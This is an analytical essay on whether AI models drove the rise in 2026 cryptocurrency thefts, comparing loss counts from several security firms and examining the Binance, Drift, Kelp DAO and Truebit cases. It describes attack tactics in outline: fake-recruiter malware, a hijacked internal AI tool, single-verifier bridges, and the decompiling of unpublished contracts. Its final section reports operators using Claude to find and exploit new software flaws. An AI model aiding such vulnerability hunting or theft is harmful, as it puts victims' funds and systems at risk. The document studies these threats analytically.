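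Immunefi counted 97 hacks in all of 2025 and, according to a July 2026 report by The Block, 207 in six months. A reader comparing these counts could conclude that the annual rate had more than quadrupled.

The 97 and the 207 come from different series. Immunefi's *What an Onchain Hack Actually Costs* counts 71 hacks in 2021, 66 in 2022, 97 in 2023, 94 in 2024 and 97 in 2025. The 207 and the accompanying $972 million match the figures TRM Labs reports from its own dataset, so Immunefi probably took both from there. TRM Labs counts hacks more broadly. It found 83 in the first half of 2025 alone, which would leave only 14 for the rest of the year if Immunefi's total of 97 followed the same rules.

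The fair comparison uses TRM Labs' counts for both years. It recorded 83 hacks in the first half of 2025 and 207 in the first half of 2026, which is still a very large increase of about 150%.

The same caution applies to the size of thefts. Dividing $972 million by 207 thefts gives an average of $4.7 million, compared with Immunefi's average of $24.5 million for 2024 and 2025, so the average theft seems to have shrunk by four-fifths. The average also fell when figures for both years come from a single list. TRM Labs' figures for the first half of 2025 imply an average of about $28 million, or about $10 million without Bybit. Excluding Drift and Kelp DAO lowers the 2026 average to $1.9 million.

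The medians are harder to compare. The median theft in Immunefi's list for 2024 and 2025 was $2.2 million, while TRM Labs gives a median of about $219,000 for 2026, a tenth as much. Different rules for which thefts to count could produce this gap even if thieves behaved the same way. Suppose a list contains 100 thefts with a median of $2 million, and its owner starts to include smaller thefts, adding 110 of $50,000 each. The total rises by only $5.5 million, but the median falls to $50,000.

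CertiK's records suggest that this is much of what happened. In the second quarter of 2024, its median loss per incident was $204,614 and its average was $3.7 million. Both figures are close to TRM Labs' for 2026, and they predate every model in this debate. The typical theft is about $200,000 in any year if small thefts are counted, so that figure is not by itself evidence that AI has made small protocols worth robbing.

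CertiK's counts also complicate the claim of a record. CertiK found 408 incidents in the first half of 2024 and 344 in the first half of 2026, a fall of 16 percent. Phishing explains at least some of the fall. Without phishing, the 2024 count was 258. The 2026 count includes some phishing, so other incidents rose by at most a third. That is a much smaller increase than TRM Labs found, even though it covers two years instead of one.

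Blockaid's increase is the steepest, but I would not rely on it. Unchained's *Crypto Lost $1.1 Billion Across 212 Exploits in H1 2026* (2026) reports that Blockaid verified about 3.4 times as many incidents in six months as in the whole of 2025. That implies only about 62 for 2025, while TRM Labs found 83 in half of that year. Blockaid went from counting far fewer thefts than TRM Labs to counting slightly more, and the most likely reason is that it got better at finding them.

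PeckShield's monthly counts of major thefts also come from a single source. It counted about 20 in September 2025, according to Live Bitcoin News' *September Crypto Hacks Drop to $127M but Major Exploits Persist*. It counted 40 in June 2026, 56 in October and 64 in November. These counts cover only four months, but they are consistent with TRM Labs' report that thefts have become more than twice as common, and they suggest the rise continued after Amador's interview.

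### The year with and without Binance

CertiK put gross losses for 2026 through the end of October at about $9.2 billion, the highest annual figure it has recorded. PeckShield's total was $8.6 billion, according to InternetUA's *Збитки від хакерських атак у жовтні сягнули $6,48 млрд* (2026). Adding each firm's November figure and then removing Binance gives the following.

| Counter | January–November 2026 | Without Binance |
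|---|---|---|
| CertiK | About $9.5 billion | About $3.2 billion |
| PeckShield | About $8.9 billion | About $2.6 billion |

Roughly two-thirds of the year's losses therefore come from one theft, or 71 percent if one uses PeckShield's total.

How 2026 compares with 2025 depends almost entirely on whether the largest thefts are counted. *Crypto Hack Losses Triple in 2026* (Francis, 2026) reports losses of $8.74 billion for 2026 up to the beginning of November and $2.51 billion for 2025, which is more than a threefold increase. Excluding only the Binance theft, the largest of 2026, lowers that year's total to $2.44 billion, slightly below 2025. Also excluding the Bybit theft, the largest of 2025, lowers the 2025 total to about $1.1 billion, so losses have more than doubled.

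The last comparison is the most sensible one for judging whether the danger to an ordinary protocol has changed, because it treats both years alike. It is still a poor measure of DeFi losses, since several of the largest remaining thefts were from exchanges or personal wallets, including $387.5 million from the exchange Bitget and $130 million from users of the COLDCARD wallet. The Binance theft is irrelevant to what Amador said in June, because Binance is an exchange and the theft took place more than four months after the interview.

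### Causes by count and by value

If AI helps thieves mainly by reading code, its effect should show up in thefts from smart contracts. These thefts have become the most common kind, but they account for a small part of the money stolen.

TRM Labs classified 125 of its 207 incidents in the first half of 2026, or 60 percent, as smart contract exploits. Infrastructure and operational compromises made up about 15 percent of the incidents but 76 percent of the losses, or roughly $740 million. The other categories include a $24 million robbery in which the thieves used physical force, so the 125 contract exploits account for at most about $210 million, an average of less than $1.7 million each. Infrastructure and operational compromises averaged about $24 million each.

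Hacken, a security firm that also audits contracts, found a similar split in the third quarter. Smart contract cases made up 71 of its 107 incidents (66 percent) but $228 million of the $1.18 billion lost (19 percent). The average loss was $3.2 million in smart contract cases and about $26 million in the rest.

The comparison with 2025 is awkward for Amador. Immunefi attributed about $790 million of that year's losses to code. The figures from TRM Labs and Hacken add up to less than $440 million for the first nine months of 2026, or about $585 million at an annual rate. The three firms' categories may not match, so I would not claim that losses from flawed contracts fell. But nothing here suggests that they rose sharply, even though there were many more such thefts.

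The share of losses attributed to code flaws depends on whether the category includes software other than smart contracts. The Liquid Network theft resulted from an error in the network's software, according to InternetUA, which makes it a code flaw and not an operational compromise. Its $320 million is more than Hacken's total for all smart contract cases, so Hacken must have put it in another category, presumably because the faulty program was not a smart contract. Counting it as a code flaw would raise that category's share of third-quarter losses from 19 percent to about 46 percent.

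CertiK's labels cause the opposite problem. On its dashboard, "exploit" accounts for 97.1 percent of October's losses, and "wallet compromise" for only $150.8 million. The "exploit" category can only be that large if it includes the theft from Binance's wallets. A reader who took "exploit" to mean a code flaw would conclude that such flaws caused nearly all the losses in the worst month on record.

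The Defiant writes that the April thefts from Kelp DAO and Drift drove the $444 million of wallet compromises that CertiK counted in the first half of the year, but TRM Labs puts those two thefts at $577 million. CertiK must have valued them lower or assigned part of the money to another category.

*11 Crypto Wallet Breaches Cost $208 Million in November* (Rivas, 2026) reports that eleven wallet breaches accounted for $207.6 million of the $268.2 million in losses that CertiK recorded that month. That is 77 percent, almost the same as the operational share that TRM Labs found for the first half of the year.

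In DeFi this was a reversal. Immunefi calculated that errors in protocol logic caused 89 percent of DeFi losses in 2025, and that infrastructure failures such as stolen keys caused 10 percent, down from 31 percent in 2022. Then, in a single month of 2026, Drift and Kelp DAO lost about eight times as much as thieves had taken from DeFi through infrastructure failures in all of 2025. If AI models' improved ability to read code had been the main cause of theft in early 2026, losses would probably have shifted further toward errors in protocol logic.

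### What the timing can show

TRM Labs counted 123 hacks in the second quarter of 2026, which leaves 84 for the first. The average in the first half of 2025 was about 42 a quarter, so the count had doubled before any of the three models named in Amador's interview came out. TRM Labs describes the increase as steady over the first six months of 2026. These figures roughly fit zkSecurity's date for the change, the end of 2025, though the increase could have begun some months earlier.

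The rise in thefts is weak evidence that better AI caused more of them, because any rise in crime during 2026 would have coincided with some new model. The rise still gives Amador's claim some support, since a flat number of thefts would have counted strongly against it.

The counts limit how large the effect of AI could have been. TRM Labs found 124 more hacks in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier. AI was the main cause of that increase only if at least 63 thefts would not have happened without it. If AI helps only with contract exploits, it would have to account for about half of the 125 that TRM Labs recorded, which is a lot but possible. However, contract exploits accounted for at most $210 million of the half-year's $972 million in losses, so a model that only reads code cannot have been the main reason for those losses. For AI to be the main reason, thieves would also have to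 have used it in the operational thefts, and in ways that made a difference.

Several other things could have raised the count. TRM Labs attributes the increase to a growing number of targets, since thieves can now attack thousands of protocols, tokens and contracts. That is plausible, but the number of targets would have had to more than double in a year to explain the whole increase, and the firm does not show that it did. AI could also have contributed in a way Amador did not mention, if developers who use it to write contracts launch more of them and check them less.

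Better detection is a stronger rival explanation, because firms that watch the blockchain with better tools will find small thefts they used to miss. Blockaid's figures probably reflect this, and Global Ledger, a company that analyses blockchain transactions, found that major hacks became public significantly faster in the first half of 2026 than in the period before.

The available lists suggest that thefts of several million dollars have become more frequent. These are much harder to overlook than smaller thefts, so better detection alone should not have increased their number. Half of Immunefi's 191 thefts from 2024 and 2025 took more than $2.2 million, or about four a month. CoinLab's report on November 2026 lists ten thefts of more than $3.4 million. Halborn's list for June has 11 thefts of at least $1 million from DeFi alone, whereas Immunefi's list averaged eight a month of any size,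 including thefts from exchanges. This is limited evidence, since it covers only two months from two different lists, and November's ten include a bank and an exchange. But I think it makes it unlikely that better counting explains the whole increase.

Falling asset prices can shrink the average theft in dollars even if thieves take as many coins as before, though they cannot explain an increase in the number of thefts. The Binance thieves took about 18,270 bitcoin, then worth $1.42 billion, or roughly $77,700 each. On December 1 a bitcoin cost about $60,900, so an identical theft would have been worth 22 percent less. Ether fell by about a quarter over the same weeks. A smaller average theft therefore does not necessarily mean that attacks became cheaper.

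Immunefi's loss rates imply that DeFi's total value locked (TVL) averaged about $120 billion in 2025. By the end of October 2026 it was about $84 billion, so growth in TVL does not explain why thefts became more frequent. Thieves also took a larger share of TVL. Even against the $148 billion that CryptoSlate used in its headline on Aráoz's warning, QuillAudits' $935 million for the first half of 2026 is a loss of 0.63 percent. Immunefi's $680.3 million for all of 2025 is 0.57 percent of that year's average TVL. Drift and Kelp DAO again account for most of the 2026 figure.

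That dependence on a few thefts is the main reason to distrust any argument about AI based on total losses. Annual losses rise or fall by billions of dollars depending on whether one experienced team gets into one large exchange. By PeckShield's count, the ten largest thefts made up 92.3 percent of the money lost from January to October, leaving about $660 million for everything else. TRM Labs attributes 66 percent of the losses in the first half to groups linked to North Korea, mostly because of the two thefts in April. It attributed even more money to such groups a year earlier, about $1.7 billion, when the models were weaker.

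## Investigations of the largest thefts of 2026

Most of the cryptocurrency stolen in 2026 came from seven victims: Drift Protocol and Kelp DAO in April; Tectonic, users of the COLDCARD wallet, Bitget and Liquid Network in the third quarter; and Binance in October. The six other than Tectonic lost about $7.75 billion, or 87 percent of PeckShield's total for January to November and 82 percent of CertiK's. AI models that find flaws in code could be the main reason for the year's losses only if they helped with the largest of these thefts. So far investigators have mostly found deceived staff, infected laptops and a badly configured bridge.

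The November attack on Crédit Mutuel Arkéa was about as large as the COLDCARD theft, but it was a bank robbery, not a cryptocurrency theft.

### Drift Protocol and Kelp DAO

Drift Protocol, a trading protocol on the Solana blockchain, lost $285 million around the start of April. CryptoSlate reported that the thieves had spent six months deceiving people to gain access. *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft* (Greig, 2026) describes an operation with fake companies and alleged actors, and attributes it to alleged North Korean groups. The length of the campaign suggests that the thieves had not found a flaw they could use in a public contract, because exploiting one would not have required winning anyone's trust.

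AI could still have helped with the deception. *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft* (Constantin, 2026) cites an April report by TRM Labs that described weeks of targeted manipulation in recent attacks. Researchers suggested that AI may have helped the attackers. A model can write messages and invent a company's history, but the attackers also met their targets face to face.

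Kelp DAO, which issues a token backed by deposited ether, lost $292 million around April 19 because its bridge needed approval from only one verifier, an outside service that confirms that the original assets were locked up on another blockchain. Bridges rely on verifiers because a contract on one blockchain cannot check what happens on another. Anyone who could control or fool that one verifier could get the bridge to release assets against a deposit that did not exist.

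Requiring approval from more verifiers makes a bridge much less likely to fail. Suppose an attacker has a 5 percent chance of subverting any given verifier. A bridge with a single verifier then fails 5 percent of the time, while a bridge that needs two approvals out of three fails about 0.7 percent of the time, if the verifiers are independent. In both cases, the contracts may have worked exactly as written. Bad configuration of this kind counts as an operational compromise.

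An AI agent could nevertheless plausibly have spotted Kelp DAO's weakness, as with StablR's single key, because settings like this are often visible on the blockchain. An agent could check hundreds of bridges for it in an afternoon, but so could a short script or a patient person with a list of bridges. The attacker then still had to get past the verifier. The FBI blames TraderTraitor, its name for a North Korean hacking campaign and the group behind it, according to Greig (2026), in *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft*.

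The Drift and Kelp DAO thefts matter most for what Amador said in June because they were the largest of the year up to then. They made up 91 percent of the $634 million stolen in April, and the month's other thefts totaled $57 million. DefiLlama's figures for the first quarter average $56 million a month. In dollars, Drift and Kelp DAO therefore account for all of April's increase, about half each.

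AI was the main cause of that increase only if the thieves needed it for at least one of the two thefts. Even if TRM Labs is right that they used AI, they may not have needed it. The FBI also blames TraderTraitor for the February 2025 theft from Bybit, which was about five times as large as either April theft and happened when models were much worse at reading code.

Amador's claim fits April better if it is about the number of thefts, which was far higher than in earlier months. Investigations of the Drift and Kelp DAO thefts provide no information about the others, which averaged about $2 million each.

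### COLDCARD, Tectonic, Bitget and Liquid Network

By the third quarter, thieves could in principle have used all three models named in Amador's interview, so the thefts in that quarter do not have the timing problem that affects the April thefts. They happened too late to justify what Amador said in June, but they are a fair test of whether an apocalypse followed.

COLDCARD is a device that stores private keys away from internet-connected computers. Its users lost $130 million because of a flaw in its firmware, the software built into the device. The manufacturer publishes the firmware's source code, so a thief could use an AI model to study it, as with a smart contract. Firmware flaws are also slow to fix because every owner has to install the new version.

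The case falls between two of the usual categories. If a firmware flaw exposes a key, the thief gets a stolen key, as in an operational compromise, but gets it through an error in a program. For judging Amador's claim, it makes more sense to count the case as a code flaw, because AI models are good at finding such errors. It did not involve DeFi, though.

Tectonic, on the Cronos blockchain, was the only DeFi lending protocol among the seven. Even if a flaw in its contracts caused its entire loss, that loss cannot have exceeded the $228 million that Hacken counted for all smart contract cases in the third quarter.

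The exchange Bitget lost about $387 million in September. Greig reports that the company blamed North Korean hackers. The obvious targets at an exchange are the people or systems that approve withdrawals. A flaw in Bitget's software is also possible, but thefts from exchanges have more often involved stolen keys or infected staff computers.

Among the large thefts, Liquid Network's loss of about $320 million in the same month best supports Amador's claim. The cause was an error in the network's own open-source software. A frontier model or a skilled programmer could have found it without deceiving an employee.

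After negotiations, the Liquid Network attackers returned $285 million, or 89 percent of what they took, and kept about $35 million, which would be an enormous bug bounty. TraderTraitor, by contrast, launders what it steals as fast as it can. The Liquid Network attackers were therefore probably a different kind of thief, perhaps with more skill at finding bugs than experience of hiding money. Cheap AI could well produce more such thieves, but one case is not enough to show that it has.

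Bitget and Liquid Network also account for nearly all of September's losses, much as one or two victims accounted for April's high total. If DefiLlama's September total of $742.5 million includes both, the other 33 thefts that month averaged about $1 million.

### How the thieves got into Binance

Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, published an incident report on November 3, five days after thieves took $6.34 billion from it. Its co-chief executive, Richard Teng, described a "months-long campaign" that did not depend on any single mistake.

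The campaign began in June. An engineer on the team that builds Binance's wallets searched the web for a popular AI coding tool and downloaded a tampered version. Binance's security staff noticed the infection, replaced the computer and reset the engineer's credentials. By then the attackers had learned what the engineer worked on and with whom, according to *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026).

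In September they approached another engineer, who was looking for a new job. Somebody posing as a project director at a nonexistent company messaged the engineer on a recruitment platform. Several interviews followed, including a video call with the supposed chief executive. The engineer then downloaded a coding test that contained malware, which Binance's security software did not detect.

On October 20 the attackers used this engineer's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two wallet developers' systems. Nine days later they used stolen credentials to get Binance's signing service, which authorizes withdrawals, to approve transfers to them. The first transactions took almost $400 million. Binance's staff received an alert and began to investigate, but the attackers then took $1.4 billion in bitcoin, and about 50 further transactions brought the total to $6.34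 billion.

The blockchains themselves worked normally. *The $6.4 Billion Binance Exploit* (2026), by the cryptocurrency-tracing company Chainalysis, reports that the attackers submitted validly signed authorizations on Ethereum, and that other Binance wallets appeared to send funds through ordinary signed transfers. *North Korea Steals USD 6.36 Billion From Binance*, by Chainalysis' competitor TRM Labs, likewise reports evidence that the signing infrastructure was compromised.

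More than half of the stolen assets, about $3.46 billion, were stablecoins. This helped Binance because stablecoin issuers can freeze their coins, whereas nobody can freeze bitcoin or ether. Tether froze its coins on Ethereum 37 minutes after they reached the attackers, and Circle froze about $823 million before the attackers could exchange any of it, according to 蕃新聞's *Elliptic追蹤幣安駭款* (2026), a summary of a report by Elliptic, another tracing company.

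The attackers knew they had little time. Chainalysis found that they exchanged $325 million in stablecoins for $285 million in ether in just under 20 minutes. They lost $40 million in the exchange, presumably because such large, hurried trades move the price against the trader. Binance responded more slowly than it might have because its staff had to work out how to revoke the attackers' access during the theft.

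Stablecoin issuers, exchanges and police had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion by early November, or 45 percent of the total. That money does not automatically go back to Binance. The exchange had not confirmed by November 22 how much it had received, according to Radar Digital's *Binance hack* (2026), and another $2.35 billion was still in wallets linked to the attack.

### North Korea and its denial

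Radcliffe's *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft* quotes an October 31 FBI statement blaming North Korea for the theft. The US Secret Service, Chainalysis and TRM Labs agreed. Chainalysis based its assessment on blockchain activity in the hours after the theft. Their agreement is weaker evidence than four separate investigations would be, because all four can read the same public ledger, but Binance's account of fake recruiters also matches what North Korean groups have done before.

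On November 2 Kim Yo Jong, the sister of North Korea's leader, denied the accusation and called it an "absurd" attempt to damage the country's international image. She said the government opposed malicious acts in cyberspace and accused the United States of confiscating stolen cryptocurrency itself. The denial is little evidence either way, because North Korea would have issued one whether or not it was responsible.

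The attribution matters to Amador's claim because these groups were stealing on a large scale before the current models existed. Chainalysis attributes more than $13 billion in losses since 2021, and almost 90 percent of the losses in 2026, to North Korea. Greig notes that the tactics in Binance's report resemble those of dozens of North Korean attacks over the past five years. If the same groups are stealing more with the same methods, better AI is one possible reason, but so are practice, persistence and luck in choosing a victim.

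The Binance theft probably explains all of the rise in the average loss from a North Korean attack, which Chainalysis puts at $50 million in 2021 and $185 million in 2026. Applying Chainalysis's 90 percent to PeckShield's and CertiK's totals for the year through October gives between $7.7 billion and $8.3 billion, or 42 to 45 attacks at $185 million each. Without Binance, the average would be between about $34 million and $44 million, less than in 2021. This estimate is rough because it combines figures from different companies, but it gives no sign that the typical North Korean attack has become larger.

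### AI as a way in and AI as a finder of flaws

AI appears twice in Binance's account, both times as a way for the attackers to gain access. The June download used the name of a popular AI coding tool as bait, and in October the attackers took over an AI tool that Binance's staff used. Neither case involved a model that searched code for a flaw.

The bait could have been almost anything that engineers download. Attackers have disguised malware as useful software for decades, and they now disguise it as AI tools because many people are searching for them. The internal tool is more interesting because a company that gives an AI tool access to many of its systems also gives that access to anyone who takes over the tool. Without the internal tool, the attackers would have needed another route from one engineer's computer to two others. They might have found one, since they had several weeks and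 already controlled a computer inside the company.

This supports a different worry from Amador's, that companies are adopting AI tools faster than they secure them. A thief can exploit poorly secured tools without a capable model. Better models would increase the danger only indirectly, by leading more companies to connect such tools to important systems.

Security experts told Bloomberg that North Korean hackers may also be using AI models to study targets, identify weaknesses and trick employees. Constantin describes this assessment as unconfirmed, but the article's headline states it as fact. The supposed chief executive in the video call might have been a deepfake or a real person with a convincing cover story.

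zkSecurity's argument about cheap attempts applies to deception as well. Binance said it had stopped 57 North Korean attempts to break in during 2026. If each had an independent 2 percent chance of success, the attackers had about a 68 percent chance of succeeding at least once. A group that can run twice as many fake recruiters with the same staff raises its chance to about 90 percent, even if none of them is any more convincing.

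Some evidence suggests that this is happening in a related fraud, in which North Koreans apply for jobs at foreign companies. *How North Korea perfected the crypto heist* (Sabin, 2026) cites Pindrop Security, which sells tools for detecting fake voices and video, as saying that one in 47 applications to its customers came from North Koreans this year, compared with one in 343 last year. Part of this sevenfold increase may reflect better detection or a change in Pindrop's customers, and applying for a job under a false name differs from posing as an employer.

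Many commentators cited the speed of the Binance theft as a sign that AI was used. Roberts (2026) accepts in *Binance will survive the $6.3 billion hack* that there is no evidence AI agents carried out the attack, but argues that its speed and the spread of the money across thousands of wallets suggest the hackers at least use AI to improve their methods. Eric Jardine of Chainalysis told Sabin that the transactions came too fast for a person to have approved each one.

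Speed is evidence of automation, but not necessarily of AI agents, because a short prewritten program can send a thousand payments in an hour. Elliptic found that the transfers came at fixed intervals and in preset amounts, and that the software repeated transactions that had failed. An AI agent would probably have changed its approach after a failure. Elliptic also found that new methods appeared in stages every few hours, with pauses that resembled human working hours. It concluded that there was no evidence of AI agents making decisions, 蕃新聞 reports.

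Elliptic's conclusion covers only the laundering, which the people who broke into Binance may not have done. Michael Barnhart, who tracks North Korean hackers at the security firm DTEX, told Greig that TraderTraitor quickly hands stolen funds to Chinese money launderers, so people watching the blockchain are watching the launderers rather than the hackers. Investigators also cannot tell from the pattern of payments who wrote the program, because a hacker could have asked a model for it months earlier.

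### What investigators can and cannot see

Investigators are good at establishing how thieves got in. If logs show that thieves used a stolen credential to approve a transfer, they did not need a flaw in a smart contract, whatever software they had on their own computers. The case reports are therefore strong evidence against AI-found code flaws as the cause of the Binance theft, and probably of the Drift theft.

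They are much weaker evidence of whether the attackers used AI before the break-in. A recruiter's message looks the same to the recipient whether a person or a model wrote it, and research on an engineer's colleagues leaves nothing on the victim's systems. The best evidence would be on the attackers' computers or in the records of the company that ran the model. At Binance, the attackers also used what Teng called a "self-destruct mechanism" to erase their tools and traces as they went.

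Investigators can give very different accounts of the same theft. On October 31, Sabin reported TRM Labs' finding that the attackers had started to prepare only 36 hours before the theft. Three days later, Binance dated the start of the campaign to June. The accounts probably differ because TRM Labs was looking at the blockchain, where a fake job interview leaves no record.

AI use is so hard to detect that a lack of evidence for it is only weak evidence that thieves did not use it. If thieves had used AI in all seven of the large thefts, and investigators had a 10 percent chance of detecting it in each, there would be about a 48 percent chance that they detected it in none.

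A company that has lost billions also has reason to describe the theft as a sophisticated campaign by a hostile state, which is less embarrassing than admitting to a careless download or blaming a teenager. Binance has hired an outside security company to check its findings, which should make its account more reliable. It has already disclosed that its staff caught the same attackers in June and that its security software missed the malware in September, neither of which is flattering.

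The largest thefts receive the most attention, and few companies will pay for a long investigation of a $200,000 loss. If AI mainly helps people rob small protocols, the best-documented cases will therefore miss most of its effect.

### The share due to code flaws

Liquid Network and COLDCARD users together lost $450 million to software errors, about 6 percent of the $7.75 billion. If Tectonic lost $228 million, the most that is consistent with Hacken's count, and lost all of it through a contract flaw, the share would be about 8.5 percent. Even if AI found all of these flaws, they would not account for most of the total.

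Without Binance, code flaws account for a much larger share of the losses, about 32 percent, or 41 percent with the highest possible figure for Tectonic. These percentages assume that Bitget's loss was operational. If a code flaw caused it, code flaws would account for most of the remaining losses.

| Victim and date | Amount | What failed | Attribution | Evidence of AI use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
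| Drift Protocol, April | $285 million | Operational: six months of deception | North Korea, according to most observers | TRM Labs' inference from the attackers' sophistication |
| Kelp DAO, April | $292 million | Operational: bridge with a single verifier | North Korea, according to the FBI | TRM Labs' inference from the attackers' sophistication |
| COLDCARD users, third quarter | $130 million | Code flaw in the device's firmware | Not established | Not established |
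| Tectonic, third quarter | Roughly $100 million or more | Not established | Not established | Not established |
| Bitget, September | $387 million | Probably operational | North Korea, according to Bitget | Not established |
| Liquid Network, September | $320 million, of which $285 million returned | Code flaw in the network's software | Not established | Not established |
| Binance, October 29 | $6.34 billion, of which $2.85 billion frozen or intercepted | Operational: infected computers and stolen credentials | North Korea, according to the FBI; North Korea denies it | AI tools as bait and as a way in; no evidence that AI agents ran the laundering |

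## Signs that thieves used AI to find flaws

Signs that AI models helped thieves by reading code are most likely to appear in thefts from smart contracts, most of which were far smaller than the thefts from Binance, Drift and Kelp DAO. The public evidence about these thefts is largely that thieves have robbed contracts whose code is hard to read and contracts that their developers had neglected or retired. AI would explain these patterns, but so would several other things. The strongest evidence that criminals use AI to find new flaws comes from an AI company's own records, and it concerns other kinds of software.

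### Contracts with unpublished code

Programmers write a smart contract in a language people can read, and a compiler translates it into bytecode, which is instructions for machines. Only the bytecode has to be on the blockchain. Most large protocols also publish the readable version, and public websites check that it matches the bytecode. The industry calls a contract without a published readable version "unverified". Some teams withhold the readable version to protect business secrets or deter attackers, but most blockchains cannot hide the bytecode, as Yang, Qin and colleagues (2025) note in *Insecurity Through Obscurity*.

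BeInCrypto's *AI Pipelines Give Attackers Structural Advantage Over Crypto Defenders, Chainalysis Says* reports that Chainalysis found thieves took at least $36.7 million from unverified contracts in six months. That total comes from four exploits. The largest, at Truebit, took $26.2 million, or 71 percent, and the other three averaged $3.5 million. Crowdfund Insider's *AI Is Accelerating Discovery of DeFi and Smart Contract Attack Vectors* reports five affected protocols.

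Chainalysis argues that, because of AI, hiding a contract's readable code no longer offers much protection. A decompiler turns bytecode back into code a programmer can follow, but the result is tedious to read, and a skilled person used to spend days on one contract. Chainalysis said that this work can now be "partially automated across an entire blockchain's unverified contract inventory", and that attackers who automate it can cover far more contracts than the defenders watching for them.

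These claims are about what AI makes possible, and in the statements BeInCrypto quotes, Chainalysis does not claim that a model found the flaw in any of the robbed contracts. BeInCrypto itself went further, writing that Chainalysis "ties the surge to AI-assisted exploit development", but its article gives no figure for an earlier period, so a reader cannot tell whether there was a surge. Crowdfund Insider also went further, with a headline that presents faster discovery through AI as something the report revealed.

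The $36.7 million is also only about 4 percent of the $972 million that TRM Labs counted in all cryptocurrency thefts in the first half of 2026, although the two periods may not match exactly. A better test of Chainalysis's argument would be whether unverified contracts make up a growing share of contract exploits. If models had removed the protection that unreadable code used to give, that share should have risen since 2025, even if thefts from published contracts also rose.

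According to Chainalysis, these contracts were also vulnerable because honest researchers cannot easily read unpublished code, and several of the robbed protocols had left the contracts out of their bug bounty programs. A flaw could therefore go unnoticed for years, and the first capable thief to look might have found it with or without AI.

### The Truebit theft

Truebit, which handles costly computations for other blockchain projects, lost 8,535 ether on January 8, 2026. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, valued the loss at $26.44 million, slightly more than Chainalysis did. The vulnerable contract had been on Ethereum since 2021.

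Twelve days earlier, the same address had taken 5 ether from a protocol called Sparkle. That was worth about $15,500 at the price implied by The Record's figures. Chainalysis concluded that the thief had been "methodically searching for vulnerabilities", moving from small targets to a very large one. Rekt, a site that covers cryptocurrency thefts, reports in *Truebit* that the security firm BlockScope traced the thief's funding back to November, which suggests at least five weeks of preparation.

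Several security researchers suspected that AI had helped. Gabi Urrutia of Halborn called the theft a likely candidate in DL News' *Crypto hackers armed with AI stand to make millions of dollars*, though the article noted that nobody had confirmed AI's involvement. Urrutia reasoned that old contracts with pricing errors become attractive targets when AI can sort through old code cheaply.

That argument is about the victim and offers little evidence about the thief. Security tools looked for this well-known type of error long before language models could read code. A methodical search is evidence of patience and organization, but skilled thieves had both before 2026. The Sparkle theft is a little stronger as evidence of AI use, because $15,500 is poor pay for a specialist who needs weeks to understand a contract but good pay for an afternoon's work. But the theft could also have been a rehearsal,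 or the thief could have come across the flaw while looking for a bigger target.

Thieves robbed Truebit four weeks before Anthropic released Opus 4.6 and months before the release of any of the three models named in Amador's interview. That timing counts against the strongest version of his claim and better fits zkSecurity's view that the change came at the end of 2025. By then AI agents could already find new flaws in recently deployed contracts, as Anthropic showed in simulations.

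Truebit could also have prevented the theft by ordinary means. Cantina, a security firm, points out that the project could upgrade its contracts and repeatedly passed up chances to have them reviewed again. Cantina also believes that AI makes unpublished code easier to analyse. The neglect would have been dangerous whether or not the thief used AI.

### Old and abandoned protocols

Truebit's contract was old but still in use. Thieves have also robbed systems that their developers had retired, such as Aztec Connect, a service that bundled private transactions before sending them to Ethereum. In June 2026 it lost about $2.2 million twice within a few days, according to zkSecurity, and the two thefts used different flaws in different parts of the system.

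Retired contracts make good targets because they can hold money for years after everyone has stopped watching them. Urrutia expects AI to make such contracts easier to find, including copies of old code that a team has reused without checking it. A model can do this just by recognising known types of flaw in code that nobody has looked at recently.

A sudden cluster of such thefts would fit this explanation well. Suppose that 100 old contracts each contain a serious flaw, and that thieves search so rarely that each flaw has a 2 percent chance of being found in a given year. Thieves would find about two a year. If searching became easier and the chance rose to 20 percent, they would find about 20 in the first year, even though none of the contracts had changed. The number would then fall to about 16 in the second year and 13 in the third, because each theft would leave one fewer flawed contract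 to find.

This prediction is useful because other causes of more theft, such as developers launching more bad contracts, would not run out in the same way. But it will take some years to test, and for now the cluster is small. PeckShield's count of hacks, which zkSecurity cites, rose from 20 in March to around 40 in each of the next three months, but it does not separate hacks of old contracts from hacks of new ones.

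The age of the robbed contracts is also less remarkable than it looks. DeFi became large in 2020 and 2021, so before 2025 thieves had very few five-year-old contracts to rob. As DeFi ages, the average age of robbed contracts will rise even if thieves pick targets at random. A fair comparison would divide the number of old contracts robbed each year by the number of old contracts that still held money that year.

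### Other explanations

Publicity from the first Aztec Connect theft could explain the second. Thieves who read about it learned that the retired system still held millions of dollars and had at least one serious flaw, so they had good reason to look for another. Two thefts in a few days are therefore much weaker evidence that searching for flaws takes little effort than two unrelated thefts would be.

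Some thieves can exploit flaws that specialists have already found. THORChain, a protocol for swapping assets between blockchains, lost $10.8 million in May to one such flaw in its method of jointly signing transactions. An AI model might have helped a thief turn published research on the flaw into a working attack, but a competent programmer could have done the same, and THORChain could have acted on the research first.

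Ordinary automation is a more general alternative explanation. Stephen Ajayi of Hacken told DL News that attackers now probe thousands of contracts within minutes, and that the firm sees repeated, identical attempts against many contracts at once. He called this consistent with "scripted or agent-driven reconnaissance", a phrase that covers both ordinary scripts and AI agents. Such repetition suggests a fixed script more than an AI agent, as it did in the laundering after the Binance theft.

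There are human explanations too. A former developer may remember a weakness in a system that the team has since abandoned. Thieves may also have turned to old contracts because they read predictions about AI and concluded that someone else would soon take the money. In that case AI would have contributed to the thefts without finding any of the flaws.

### What Anthropic found in its own records

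AI companies can see what people ask their models to do, which blockchain investigators cannot. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. None of the hacking or fraud cases in the report is a theft from a smart contract.

Two of the cases nevertheless come close to what Amador described. In one, a group of Chinese-speaking operators set up Anthropic's model Claude to look for flaws in security and network products around the clock. One part of the effort turned up more than a dozen possible new flaws in one month. In the other, a lone French-speaking activist used Claude to develop an attack on a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, the website software, and used the attack to break into at least four sites.

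This is strong evidence that malicious people have used AI to find or exploit new flaws, because Anthropic could examine the work itself. It also makes similar use against smart contracts more likely, since a contract is usually much shorter than the software inside a network device. But the Chinese-speaking group was spying and the activist wanted political data, so neither case shows how often thieves use these methods to steal cryptocurrency.

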